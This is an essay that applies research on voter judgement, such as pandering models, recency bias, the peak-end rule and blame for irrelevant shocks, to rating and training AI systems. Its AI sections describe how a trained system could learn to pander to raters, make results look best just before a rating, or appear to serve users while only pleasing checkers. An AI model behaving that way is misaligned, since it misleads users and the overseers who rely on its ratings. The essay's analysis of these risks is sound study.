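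The politician reliably makes the right first choice if v × q is above 1, where v is the value of staying in office relative to the value of getting one's preferred policy now, and q is the chance that results arrive before the vote. If staying in office is worth twice as much as the policy, q has to be above 50 percent, and full pandering remains possible when q is 25 percent or less. Between those levels, politicians who share the public's aims do what they think is right, while some of the others make the popular choice when it is also right.

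Politicians who care less about office follow their own preferences, so voters can use the first decision to remove some of those with the wrong aims. In the example, this gives 1.63 right decisions, slightly more than a tenured official's 1.6.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials do best when the public knows little about the issue, when results come slowly, and when finding the right answer takes expensive research, because a politician who plans to pander has no reason to do that research. Tenured officials can also protect a minority from a majority that would do it serious harm. As evidence that accountability changes decisions, Maskin and Tirole cite Timothy Besley and Abigail Payne's finding that people file more employment discrimination charges in American states where judges face re-election. This finding fits the theory but doesn't show whether elected or appointed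 judges decide more cases correctly.

Woon (2014) tested the version without early results in *An Experimental Study of Electoral Incentives and Institutional Choice*. Participants played politicians and voters and received payoffs that depended on their choices. Politicians knew which of two policies was right and whether they shared the voter's interests, and re-election was worth more to them than getting their preferred policy. Voters saw only which policy the politician chose, then chose between the politician and an unknown challenger.

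In theory, politicians in this game can't follow their own preferences for long. If they did, voters who saw a politician choose the popular policy would think it more likely that the politician shared their interests. With the numbers in the table above, their estimate would rise from 80 to 86 percent, while the unpopular policy would lower it to 73 percent. Voters would therefore reward the popular policy, and politicians would learn to choose it regardless of what they knew.

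Voters in the experiment re-elected politicians more often for choosing the popular policy, but they also tended to favour incumbents in general, which weakened the incentive to pander. Most politicians didn't pander, even though pandering would have earned them more on average. When Woon let voters choose the system, half were willing to give up the power to punish politicians. The others preferred to keep elections or to decide for themselves, both of which offered lower expected payoffs. The results were similar when the instructions described the game as an economic one, but not when the instructions were abstract. The participants were ordinary people playing a short game, and career politicians may be much better at spotting what wins votes.

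### When a better-informed judge gets worse behaviour

Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita argue that voters who know more will not necessarily get better government, because politicians may respond by changing how they behave.

In their main model, moderate politicians always choose the voter's preferred policy, while extremists prefer something else. Some voters see only how well off they are, which depends on the policy and on luck. For an extremist facing such a voter, each small step towards the centre slightly improves the chance of re-election, so the extremist moves part of the way. A voter who can see the policy itself will reject anything short of full moderation. The extremist then has to imitate a moderate completely or give up on re-election, and gives up if:

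w ≤ 1 / (5 − 3m)

Here w is the weight that people give to the next term, 1 − w is the weight they give to the current one, and m is the share of politicians who are moderate. If half are moderate, extremists give up when w is below about 0.29.

Suppose w is 0.2 and an extremist's preferred policy is 0.8 away from the voter's on some scale. With an informed voter, the extremist chooses 0.8 and loses the election. With an uninformed voter, the extremist moves to about 0.69. In the model, the voter's loss is the square of the distance, so the expected loss over the two terms is 0.288 for the informed voter and 0.250 for the uninformed one. The informed voter is better at removing extremists, but that gain doesn't make up for the worse policy in the first term.

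When people care more about the next term, an extremist facing an informed voter imitates a moderate perfectly. The voter gets a good policy now but can't tell which politicians are extreme, so more extremists stay in office for the next term. Either kind of voter can be better off, depending on the parameter values.

Seeing an agent's effort can do similar harm. In a second model, politicians differ in ability and choose how hard to work. If work is at least as productive for able politicians as for others, voters are better off not seeing how hard a politician works. A voter who can see effort allows for it when judging ability, so extra work does less to make a politician look able. In the policy model, voters can even be better off if they hold politicians responsible for events that politicians don't control.

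Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita object to drawing conclusions about how well democracy works from studies of how well voters judge, without considering how politicians respond. They don't recommend keeping voters ignorant. In their models, informed and rational voters would be better if politicians' behaviour were fixed.

### What carries over to AI training

The same objection applies to testing raters on a fixed set of AI answers, because the ratings may stop being informative once a model is trained on them, as in the shopping study.

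Unlike voters, a developer can choose a reward rule before training and apply it to every answer, with no challenger to tempt it away from the rule. This largely removes Fearon's problem during training. The problem can return when the developer chooses which finished model to release, because the developer then has good reason to pick the one that looks best for the future.

A leader who is sure to miss the threshold has nothing more to lose, because voters can do no worse than remove them. A developer can avoid this problem by rating a disaster far below a merely disappointing result, as in Christiano's bridge example.

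Finer grades don't always improve an agent's results, though. In the threshold example, suppose the judge adds a smaller prize, worth 40, for a result of 10. Some leaders who would have given up now do a little, but others who would have reached 50 settle for 10. The average result falls from 25 to about 21. No graded scale with a top prize of 100 can beat the single threshold in that example, where each unit of effort is equally hard. Graded rewards are more useful when each extra unit of effort is harder than the last.

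Voters have to vote on election day even if a policy's results aren't known yet, but a developer can wait for results before rating an answer. Waiting would remove the incentive to pander in the example with policies A and B. Among the cases with known results, B would be right 63 percent of the time and would earn the higher average rating, even if results rarely arrived. But this works only if results are equally likely to become known whichever answer the AI system gave. Otherwise, leaving out unresolved cases would hide mistakes such as wrongly talking a shopper out of a television.

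The politicians in these models have fixed aims and abilities, but training changes the agent's aims and abilities, so a sanction for past conduct also achieves part of what voters achieve by selecting a different politician.

An AI system can therefore learn to pander without any foresight, because training reinforces whatever earns high ratings. The politicians in Woon's laboratory game had to notice that the popular choice would win votes, and most of them didn't act on it. Their restraint in a short game is little reassurance about a language model trained on a huge number of ratings.

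Good ratings may also be weak evidence of why a system behaves well. When results come quickly in Maskin and Tirole's model, every politician who badly wants re-election makes the right choice before the vote, including those who will do the opposite afterwards. An AI system with excellent hindsight ratings may have learned to serve its users' interests, or only to produce results that look good to the people who check them. Its ratings could be the same either way, and the difference would matter most in work whose results nobody would see.

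## How people sum up a long period, and why the end counts most

The voters in the last section's models drew the right conclusions from the results they could see. Real voters have to add up years of results, usually from memory, and they tend to judge the whole period by its end.

### The verdict as a weighted sum

Suppose a voter judges a four-year term by the economy's growth in each year. A weighted sum describes the verdict:

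Verdict = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + w₃g₃ + w₄g₄

Here g₁ is growth in the first year, w₁ is the weight the voter gives that year, and the four weights add up to 1. A voter who cares about total growth should give each year a weight of 0.25.

Government A delivers growth of 4 percent in each of its first three years and none in its last. Government B delivers none for three years and then 4 percent. A voter who weights the four years equally gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1, which is about right because A's total growth is three times as large. A voter who uses weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 gives A 1.2 and B 2.8, and so prefers B despite knowing all eight growth figures. B wins whenever the last year's weight is above 0.5.

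Voters might give the last year heavy weight because they care most about recent growth, so doing so isn't necessarily a mistake. It is recency bias only if they meant to weigh the years differently or the evidence supports different weights.

### What voters mean to weigh

American presidential elections follow economic growth in the election year far more closely than growth over the whole term. Political scientists' two standard explanations were that voters forget the early years, or that they think the election year is better evidence about the president. *Substituting the End for the Whole* (Healy and Lenz, 2014) tested both in more than two dozen surveys and experiments and found a different explanation.

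The researchers first asked people how they judged a president's economic record. People said they gave all four years roughly equal weight, with a little extra for recent ones. The researchers then showed participants charts of the economy in each year of an unnamed president's term and asked them to rate the economy over the whole term. Participants still put too much weight on the final year. Forgetting is unlikely to be the reason, because they had just seen the earlier years.

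When the researchers also supplied total growth over the term, the extra weight on the final year disappeared. In *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth* (2014), Lenz explains this with psychologist Daniel Kahneman's idea of attribute substitution, which means answering a hard question with the answer to an easier one. Voters want to know total growth, but news reports rarely give it, so voters use recent growth instead without noticing.

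Lenz found a similar pattern in a 2012 YouGov poll about Barack Obama's first term. Respondents rated the economy since 2008 on a four-point scale, then rated it separately for 2009, 2010, 2011 and "these days". Each additional point for "these days" went with a 0.44-point higher rating of the whole period, compared with 0.15 points for 2011. But some respondents may have taken "these days" to cover much of the term, and a poll can't show which opinion came first.

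The bias may have decided elections. *Study looks for reason, solutions for voters' short-term view of economic returns* (Maclay, 2014) reports other researchers' calculations that voters would have chosen a different president in 1952, 1968 and 2000 if they had used all four years of economic results. Such calculations assume that nothing else would have changed, including how the candidates campaigned.

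### The peak-end rule

Kahneman and colleagues found the same habit outside politics, in studies of pain. In a 1993 experiment, they asked 32 students to hold a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt. When the students had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one plus 30 seconds more.

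The peak-end rule describes this pattern. People remember an episode as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last moment:

Remembered value ≈ (peak + end) / 2

The length of an episode has little effect on how people later judge it, which psychologists call duration neglect. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied colonoscopies lasting 4 to 69 minutes and found almost no relationship between a procedure's length and how bad patients later said it had been.

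Under this rule, Government A scores 2, the average of its best year and its last, and Government B scores 4. A government that had 4 percent growth in its first year and none afterwards would also score 2, so A's two additional years of growth do not raise its score.

Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Economic voting behavior*, looked for the peak-end rule in 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020. Governments won more votes when the average of their best year's growth and their election-year growth was higher. The best year had the stronger effect, and less-educated voters relied on the rule more. If that is right, voters give extra weight to the best year of a term as well as to its end. But a term with one excellent year also tends to have higher growth overall, so election results alone are weak evidence about what voters remember.

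The students' choice may have been reasonable, because a less unpleasant memory has some value of its own. But an AI system trained on remembered discomfort could learn to prolong an unpleasant task so that it ended more gently, even for someone who wanted as little pain as possible.

### Games in which every round counts equally

Voters may focus on the election year for sensible reasons that a survey would miss. The 2012 game by Gregory Huber, Seth Hill and Gabriel Lenz ruled out most of these reasons. Participants received tokens from an allocator in each of 32 rounds, and after round 16 they chose whether to keep or replace the allocator.

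The allocator's quality never changed, so the first 16 payments were equally informative. A random replacement would pay 1,200 tokens a round on average, so the best rule was to keep any allocator who had averaged more than that and replace the rest. Participants kept about 80 percent of allocators above the cut-off, but also about 60 percent of those below it. They could tell good allocators from bad ones to some extent, but they were too reluctant to replace the bad ones.

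Huber and colleagues then changed the game in three ways:

- Some participants learned about the choice early and others only shortly before making it. Late notice made people give more weight to recent payments.
- A lottery that had nothing to do with the allocator changed how much participants had won. It also affected whether they kept the allocator.
- A question about satisfaction, asked before the choice, drew attention to recent payments and increased their weight.

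These biases appeared even though participants were told to weigh all payments equally and earned more by doing so. The effect of late notice suggests that people who expect to judge a period keep some kind of running tally, while others have to reconstruct the period afterwards. A developer could easily apply this by telling raters at the start what they will have to judge.

Hart and Matthews built on this design and reached a more favorable view of voters. Their participants managed a factory worker for 16 weeks, then renewed the worker's contract or hired a replacement. According to *Quality Control Supplemental Materials* (2023), a worker's average output was equally likely to be any value from 950 to 1,450 units a week. Weekly output varied by chance, but the average typically stayed the same. Participants earned a bonus based on what their workers produced. Across the eleven experiments,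 7,309 people each completed one.

In one experiment with 764 participants, Hart and Matthews tested whether the timing of good and bad weeks mattered, and they report clear recency bias. But they found little support for "blind retrospection", the theory that voters reward good times and punish bad ones without considering what the person in office contributed.

The best evidence against blind retrospection comes from a version in which worker A ran the factory alone for eight weeks before worker B joined. Participants saw the factory's output and decided whether to renew B, using the early weeks as a benchmark. If they had merely reacted to output, a productive A would have helped B or made no difference. In an experiment with 849 people, each additional 100 units of weekly output after B arrived raised B's chance of renewal by about 13 percentage points, while each additional 100 before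 B arrived lowered it by about 9. The same pattern appeared in all seven tests of this kind.

People sometimes used a benchmark when they shouldn't have. In another version of the experiment, worker A left after week 8 and worker B took over. A's output then gave no information about B or the worker who might replace B, but participants still marked B down by about 5 points for every 100 units a week that A had produced.

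So people can make intelligent comparisons and still give the last weeks too much weight. Both sets of games were also easier than judging a real government or AI adviser. Hart and Matthews's games took about five minutes, and players had only one number a week to remember.

### Evidence of longer memories

Some studies of real voters find that they remember more than the final year. Christopher Wlezien (2015) concluded that American voters take account of economic conditions from before the election year. Stiers, Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2020), in *The Abiding Voter*, used surveys that questioned the same Dutch voters several times during a government's term. Voters' satisfaction early in the term helped to explain their eventual vote, even after accounting for later satisfaction, and the researchers replicated the work in the United States. However, early satisfaction may partly reflect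 a lasting attachment to the governing parties, as well as memory of what they did.

In *When evaluating a president's economic performance, voters look across their entire record*, Hellwig and Marinova (2016) asked 1,044 Americans about economic changes, randomly assigning them to consider either the past year or Obama's whole term. People weren't consistently better informed about the past year. On unemployment, 47 percent of those asked about the past year were right, compared with 60 percent of those asked about the term. On growth, the figures were 41 and 28 percent. Neither time frame had a consistently stronger link with how people planned to vote. Hellwig and Marinova conclude that voters are more misinformed than short-sighted.

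These findings don't rule out recency bias, because early years can count for something but still too little. Estimates differ on how fast the weights fall. *What's the Half-Life of the Economic Vote?* (2021) estimates that the effect of economic growth on the vote halves after about a year and a half and is close to zero after five years. Achen's *When Is Myopic Retrospection Rational?* (2012) reports other estimates for the United States. Douglas Hibbs found that each quarter counted for 95 percent as much as the one after it, and couldn't rule out equal weights. Larry Bartels and John Zaller used slightly different versions of Hibbs's model and got 70 or 80 percent.

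Small differences between those figures compound over 16 quarters. The table converts each figure into weights for a four-year term and applies them to the two governments from the start of this section.

| Estimate | Weight on first year | Weight on last year | Government A (4, 4, 4, 0) | Government B (0, 0, 0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Hibbs, 95% a quarter | 18% | 33% | 2.7 | 1.3 |
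| Half-life of 18 months | 11% | 44% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Bartels and Zaller, 80% a quarter | 4% | 61% | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Bartels and Zaller, 70% a quarter | 1% | 76% | 1.0 | 3.0 |

On the more favourable estimates, voters still choose the government with more growth, although by a smaller margin than it deserves. On the others, they choose the one with less growth. There have been too few presidential elections to settle the question, so the experiments are especially useful. They show that the bias exists, but not how large it is when people have lived through the period.

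### When the end deserves more weight

A judge choosing for the future may have good reason to give recent results more weight. If a president's competence changes over time, last year's performance predicts next year's better than performance from three years ago does. Economists have often modelled this by assuming that competence from more than a period or so back is irrelevant.

Achen shows that this justification is fragile. He adds the realistic assumption that some administrations are consistently better than others, so every year in office gives voters some information about an administration's quality. A rational voter can then give the oldest year the most weight. With one set of values, the weights are 0.44, 0.38, 0.25 and 0, from the oldest year to the year just before the election. This happens because the income the voter sees includes some temporary noise. If luck pushed income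 up last year, growth looked good then but will probably look worse next year as the luck fades.

Achen considers this behaviour bizarre and offers another model, in which rational voters concentrate on recent years in ordinary times. The model also predicts that they will look further back when the economy is very volatile, and Achen found support for this in the wheat-growing counties of Montana, where incomes fluctuated sharply in the 1930s.

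Someone choosing an AI assistant that the developer updates every month should likewise care most about how it performed lately. But someone rating one piece of its advice from two years ago is trying to find out how much good the advice did, so benefits in the first year should count as much as those in the second.

### Raters of AI systems

Studies of chatbot ratings show that the end of a conversation often influences the overall rating more than earlier parts do. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), paid raters judged each of a chatbot's replies and then the whole conversation. Ratings of later replies generally predicted the final score better, which the researchers describe as a possible recency bias. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the last turn counted more than earlier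 turns. That could be sensible if the user came for a suggestion and got one at the end.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) found the opposite for people using a chatbot to search for information. The researchers predicted satisfaction with a session better when they gave the early turns more weight. Perhaps people who are searching judge the system by whether it answers them quickly. A developer would therefore have to measure the weights for each kind of task rather than apply a standard correction for recency.

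These weights affect what reward models learn from ratings of long tasks. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states the usual assumption that a person scores each step separately and adds the scores with equal weight. Suppose raters prefer the record 0, 0, 0, 4 to 4, 4, 4, 0 because it ended better. A reward model that assumes a plain sum can fit this preference only by scoring what happened in the last step of the preferred record too high, or the good steps in the other too low. It will then apply those wrong scores to the same events in new cases, wherever in the task they occur.

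The researchers tried to reduce the problem by looping two short videos side by side with no time limit, so that raters could review every part as often as they liked. That works for a few seconds of a simulated robot's movement, but raters can't replay a year of following financial advice.

People may not be summing results. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) tested an alternative in which raters prefer the sequence whose decisions fall least short of the best available ones. This regret model predicted real people's choices better than the summing model, and training on it produced behaviour that suited people better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the summing model for this reason and asks for comparisons of complete attempts at a task. However, a single verdict on a long attempt makes it harder to tell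 which steps deserved the credit.

An AI system may develop a peak bias in training even if the judge weighs everything correctly. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports this bias in some reinforcement learning systems that use neural networks with traces, a technique for passing credit for a reward back to earlier steps. Extreme rewards distort these systems' estimates of value unless the training method adjusts for how variable the learning signal is. The researchers argue that the human peak-end rule has the same origin, but a similar error in software is weak evidence about how human memory works.

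People can also blame a failure on whoever worked last. In an experiment by Baranski and Muñoz-Herrera (2024), three people took turns on a building task with a time limit, and reviewers watched a video and chose which of them to hire. When the team failed, reviewers were much less likely to hire the last builder. When it succeeded, they were equally likely to hire the first and last builders. If reviewers treat AI agents the same way, a developer who trains several of them to work in sequence could penalise the last one for delays that the first one caused.

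### Why a longer horizon isn't enough

Extending the horizon lets the judge see more results, but it doesn't ensure that the judge weighs them properly. Suppose an AI adviser's plan changes a client's well-being by −2 in each of the first three years and by +4 in the fourth. The total is −2, so the client would have been better off without the plan. After either one year or three, the client would rate the plan −2 and correctly disapprove of it. After four years, a client who weights the years 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 would rate it +2.2 and wrongly approve of it, despite having seen all the results.

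The bias also conflicts with Liang and colleagues' discount factor, which gives later results less weight. With a γ of 0.9 a year, the four years should have weights of about 0.29, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.21, but a judge with recency bias gives later years more weight. An agent trained on such a judge's ratings has a reason to make its results look best just before the rating, as governments do when they time their spending for elections.

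A developer could ask for a rating of each year as it ends and add up the ratings. In the example this gives −2, the right answer, because the client never has to sum anything. But it takes more of people's time, and frequent questions can change what they think, as one participant in the BITE study found. A rating of a single year may also give too much weight to that year's peak and end.

### Showing the judge a cumulative record

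The other approach is to give the judge the total. This is the best-supported remedy in the voting research, since Healy and Lenz found that people stopped giving extra weight to the election year when they saw total growth figures. They suggest that US statistical agencies report growth over the president's term next to the latest figures. Maclay explains that these agencies are non-partisan and that the media generally report the data in the form the agencies release them.

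The factory games offer some further support. In one, Hart and Matthews gave every participant a short report before the decision, showing worker B's average output, how it compared with A's, or the bonus earned so far. With these reports, each additional 100 units a week raised the chance of renewal by about 19 percentage points, compared with 13 in the similar experiment without reports. These were separate experiments with different participants, so the reports may not account for the whole difference.

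Unlike real voters, Healy and Lenz's participants didn't know which president they were judging. Many voters would look for reasons to dismiss a total that reflected badly on their own party, and users who have grown fond of an AI system might do the same.

Growth is also unusually easy to add up, because income comes in a single unit and most people agree that more is better. A year of advice about a career or a marriage has no natural total, and anyone who constructs one has to decide, for example, how many good evenings make up for a lost friendship. Those decisions become part of what the AI system is trained to achieve, whether or not the user would agree. A total can also hide a disaster among many small gains, so a useful record would list the worst results separately.

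Whoever compiles the record can therefore influence the verdict using only accurate figures. Hellwig and Marinova describe two newspapers' coverage of the same report of 171,000 new American jobs shortly before the 2012 election. The Washington Post compared employment with the previous quarter and was optimistic. The Wall Street Journal compared it with 2008 and noted that unemployment was still no lower than when Obama took office.

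People also have to trust whoever compiles the record. American voters can get economic figures from non-partisan agencies, but no equivalent agency reports on AI systems yet. The system itself could most easily compile the record, since it already has the conversations and could summarise a year of them in seconds, but it would be writing the evidence for its own rating. The developer also has a commercial interest in good ratings. For a financial adviser, the record could come straight from the client's bank, with the start date and the comparison fund fixed before the advice begins.

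## Credit and blame for events the agent did not cause

When the whole market rises, even bad advisers' clients do well, so a client's bank record doesn't show how much of the growth in savings came from the adviser. A judge who looks only at results can credit or blame an agent for an irrelevant shock, which is a good or bad event that the agent neither caused nor could have handled differently. Political scientists have argued since 2002 about how often voters make this mistake. The evidence for two of their most famous examples, shark attacks and college football, is weak.

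### Shark attacks

In the summer of 1916, sharks killed four people off the New Jersey coast and in a nearby creek. *Did Deadly Shark Attacks Influence The 1916 Presidential Election?* (Spalding, 2026) describes the panic that followed. Locals patrolled the shore with shotguns, resort towns lost much of their summer income, and President Woodrow Wilson, who faced re-election that November, sent in the Coast Guard.

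In a 2002 paper, Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters punished Woodrow Wilson for the 1916 shark attacks in New Jersey. They estimated that he lost about ten percentage points in beach communities. By comparison, Herbert Hoover lost 12 points across the state in 1932, during the Great Depression. Achen and Bartels called the reaction to the attacks blind retrospection, because no government could have controlled the sharks or forced holidaymakers back to the beach.

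Their later book compared Wilson's 1912 and 1916 votes in two ways. In four beach counties, he did 3.2 points worse in 1916 than expected from his 1912 vote and the results in the rest of the state. In Ocean County, one of the four, his vote fell 12.8 points more in beach towns than in towns just inland.

If voters punish presidents for shark attacks, the president's party should have lost votes after other attacks too. Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected data on all 97 recorded fatal attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. On average, the president's party did 0.5 points worse in counties where an attack had occurred, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Attacks in an election year had no clear effect either.

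Fowler and Hall also reanalysed New Jersey. Anyone studying the state has to decide which counties to count as affected, which to leave out and what else to adjust for. Fowler and Hall repeated the analysis with 396 combinations of these choices. Wilson's estimated loss was smaller than 3.2 points in 91 percent of them, and it wasn't statistically significant in 74 percent.

The result for towns was more fragile. Achen and Bartels had left out the town of Sea Side Park because they believed it had split in two between the elections. Fowler and Hall found that it hadn't, and putting it back cut the estimated loss from 12.8 points to 5.6. When they included towns from all four beach counties and corrected for boundary changes, the loss disappeared.

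Fowler and Hall's most damaging evidence came from placebo tests, which apply the same method where the supposed cause is absent. They compared coastal and inland counties in 593 state-level results from presidential elections with no recent fatal shark attack in the state. In 32 percent of these, the gap was at least as large as New Jersey's. In 27 percent it was statistically significant, compared with the 5 percent or so expected by chance. Votes in neighbouring coastal counties tend to shift together, so 20 counties are not 20 independent observations.

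Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed shark attacks in general sway elections. In their view, the 1916 attacks mattered because they caused heavy local losses and people explicitly blamed the president. They defended their choices with political history. For example, they had left out Essex County because its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, which made that year's vote a poor baseline. In the models they considered historically sensible, Wilson's loss stayed close to 3 points. They also rejected the correction to the town data, arguing that it wrongly assumed modern voting procedures.

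Achen and Bartels responded to the placebo tests by saying that coasts differ politically from inland areas for many reasons, and that this doesn't prove the sharks had no effect. That is true, but it also makes an unusual coastal swing in 1916 weak evidence of a shark effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same criticism in *Just when you thought it was safe to go back into the water*. He also quotes Fowler and Hall's final response, which argues that the baseline year, 1912, was unusual because Wilson faced two major opponents when Theodore Roosevelt ran as a third candidate.

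*Beaches or Boarding?* (2026), published in American Politics Research a decade after Fowler and Hall's paper, re-examines the attacks and the tourist trade. Lost tourism is the most plausible way for the shark attacks to have reduced Wilson's vote, since people often vote against the government when their incomes fall. Wilson may have lost about 3 points in the beach counties, but the data are also consistent with no loss. The ten-point figure is much harder to defend because the two beach towns where people died had fewer than 300 voters each, so a few dozen people could produce a large swing.

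### College football

A football result is a cleaner test than a shark attack because nobody expects the government to influence the result or respond to it. *Irrelevant events affect voters' evaluations of government performance* (Healy, Malhotra and Mo, 2010) found that a win for the local college team in the ten days before a presidential, Senate or governor's election gave the party in office an extra 1.61 percentage points of the vote.

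Good teams win more often, and the places that have them might differ politically from other places. The working-paper version, *Do Irrelevant Events Affect Voters' Decisions?*, explains how the researchers used betting odds to isolate luck:

Surprise = actual wins − expected wins

A team that bookmakers favour by 20 points has about a 92.5 percent chance of winning, so a win counts as a surprise of only 0.075 and a loss as −0.925. Surprises were associated with changes in the vote, but expected wins weren't. As expected, games played after the election had no apparent effect on the vote. In a separate survey of 3,064 people during a 2009 college basketball tournament, unexpected wins by people's favourite teams were associated with higher approval of Barack Obama.

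Anthony Fowler and Pablo Montagnes suspected that the football result was a coincidence. In 2015 they tested four other predictions that should hold if college football affected votes, and none did. As they explain in a Journal of Politics blog post, *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections*, the effect should be stronger where people care more about college football, in the team's home county, and when the incumbent is personally running again. Professional football should also have an effect.

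In a letter, *Determining false positives requires considering the totality of evidence*, Healy and colleagues objected that Fowler and Montagnes had ignored both the betting analysis and the basketball survey. But adjusting for betting odds only removes differences in team strength. In a limited number of elections, lucky wins could still have coincided by chance with good results for incumbents.

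In 2022 Malhotra, Mo, Matthew Graham and Gregory Huber published a new analysis that covered elections up to 2016. They had registered their methods in advance to limit their freedom to pick favourable ones. The estimates became weaker, but most were still in the expected direction, and they concluded that the evidence broadly supported a football effect. Fowler and Montagnes replied that it did so only because most of the data came from the original study. In the new elections alone, most estimates were in the opposite direction.

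Combining the old data with new data can make a chance result look partly confirmed. Suppose that 1,000 original observations show an effect of 1.6 points by luck, and 400 new ones show no effect. The average across all 1,400 is still about 1.1 points.

The two sides then argued about which evidence counted as new. The 2010 study covered elections from 1964 but had betting odds only from 1985, so Graham and colleagues wanted to count their betting analysis of 1980–1984 as new. Fowler and Montagnes answered that any chance pattern in those years would affect the results with or without the odds. They also pointed out that Graham and colleagues' own plan had described those elections as part of the original sample.

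Independent evidence comes from Ireland, where Müller and Kneafsey (2021), in *Evidence for the irrelevance of irrelevant events*, matched general elections from 1922 to 2020 and local elections from 1942 to 2019 with results in Gaelic football and hurling. These sports sell about 1.5 million championship tickets a year in a country of 4.9 million people. Match results had no detectable effect on support for incumbents or governing parties, or on opinions in surveys carried out while 135 matches took place. The researchers suggest that Irish voters may know their local politicians too well to rely on mood, or may be so used to big matches that they recognise what is affecting their mood.

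Both sides of the American dispute now accept that the original estimate was too high, but they disagree about whether there is any effect. Even if the original estimate were right, the effect would rarely decide an election. It applied to a team's home county, and according to a post on the politics site Good Authority, one game would change a whole state's vote by at most 0.2 percent.

### Oil prices and the world economy

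The evidence is firmer for economic shocks, which are large and affect people's incomes directly. Justin Wolfers found that American voters punished state governors for changes in the world oil price. Andrew Leigh found that voters rewarded national leaders for global growth. Daniela Campello and Cesar Zucco (2016) found that two factors outside presidents' control, commodity prices and US interest rates, helped to predict their popularity and success at the polls in Latin American countries that depended heavily on commodity exports and foreign capital.

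Voters could avoid this mistake by benchmarking, which means judging their own economy against others. If growth is 3 percent at home and 3 percent everywhere else, the government has done nothing special. Researchers test for benchmarking by splitting growth into two parts:

Change in vote = a × (growth at home − growth abroad) + b × growth abroad

If b is zero, voters give the government no credit for a boom that lifts every country equally. If b equals a, growth abroad cancels out of the equation, so voters respond only to growth at home and don't benchmark.

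Mark Kayser and Michael Peress (2012) found that voters responded mainly to the first part, as benchmarking predicts. Vincent Arel-Bundock, André Blais and Ruth Dassonneville later argued that the usual form of the test was misleading, and they found little support for benchmarking. One difficulty is that an imprecise estimate of b can fit both theories. For example, if a is 0.8 and the estimate of b is 0.4, give or take 0.6, the true value of b could be zero (full benchmarking) or 0.8 (no benchmarking).

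Players in Hart and Matthews's factory games used a benchmark, but the games gave them all the figures. Voters have to find out how other countries are doing, or rely on journalists to make the comparison. It therefore seems well established that people can benchmark, but not that they usually do so in elections.

### Why a rational voter might respond to a hurricane

A vote that changes after a shock isn't always a mistake. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2018), in *Learning about Voter Rationality*, argue that a shock can change how much voters learn about the person in office. A governor doesn't cause a hurricane, but the damage depends partly on how well the governor maintained the drains and planned for emergencies.

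Suppose voters think their governor has a 60 percent chance of being good at the job, compared with 50 percent for the challenger. Without a hurricane they learn nothing more, so they always re-elect the governor. After a hurricane, they can see whether the governor was prepared, and they re-elect only a good one. Across many such states, hurricanes would lower the re-election rate from 100 percent to 60 percent, even though every voter behaved sensibly.

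A hurricane can also help the governor. If voters had thought the governor had only a 40 percent chance of being good, they would have chosen the challenger in calm weather. A hurricane would raise the governor's chance of re-election from zero to 40 percent.

Ashworth and colleagues express the general point with this model:

Result = (quality − severity of the disaster)^k + luck

If k is 1, a disaster lowers every governor's result by the same amount. Voters can add that amount back, so a rational voter's decision doesn't depend on the disaster. For other values of k, the disaster changes the gap between good and bad governors' results. The table shows this gap when a good governor's quality is 4 and a bad one's is 2.

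| k | Gap in results without a disaster | Gap with a disaster of severity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 5.17 | 3.60 |

The amount of luck is the same in each case, so a wider gap makes it easier for voters to tell good governors from bad ones. A disaster makes results more informative when k is 0.5, as in the hurricane example, and less informative when k is 1.5.

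This argument weakens much of the evidence against voters. A governor can't control oil prices but, as Healy and colleagues acknowledge, can try to make the state's economy less dependent on oil. Voters might therefore learn something from a slump about how the governor prepared. They can't learn anything comparable about a senator from football results, so an effect of football on votes would be much better proof of irrationality, but the evidence for that effect is much weaker.

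Researchers could separate the two explanations by looking at incumbents whom voters already expected to replace. If disasters change votes because they reveal more about the incumbent, they should help some of this group. If voters just punish incumbents for bad events, disasters should hurt this group too.

### Which errors average out in training

An AI developer has one large advantage over an electorate, which is the ability to collect verdicts from many people in different circumstances. Suppose that a later rating is the sum of the quality of the AI system's advice and a shock from the rest of the user's life:

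Rating = quality + shock

A pay rise or a bout of flu may affect how a user rates an AI. If the effects of such events are independent across ratings and average zero, the typical error they add to the mean of n ratings is their standard deviation divided by √n. With a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 ratings, that error is about 0.01. Even if football results affected people's ratings, they would matter little in a dataset drawn from many towns and weeks.

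Waiting longer makes each rating noisier, because more happens to the user in the meantime. If every month adds an independent shock of the same size, a rating after a year contains about 3.5 times as much noise as one after a month. A developer could get the same precision by collecting 12 times as many ratings, though that would be expensive.

More data can't remove a bias tied to a type of behaviour. Suppose an AI health assistant tells people with worrying symptoms to see a doctor and tells everyone else to rest. Six months later, the people it sent to a doctor are on average in worse health, because they were more ill to begin with. If they rate the assistant 0.1 lower for that reason, collecting 10 million ratings instead of 10,000 will leave the gap at 0.1 and only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

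Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a gap of 0.1 means that raters prefer the favoured behaviour only 52.5 percent of the time. But training repeatedly pushes the model in the same direction, and in this case it would teach the assistant to send fewer sick people to a doctor.

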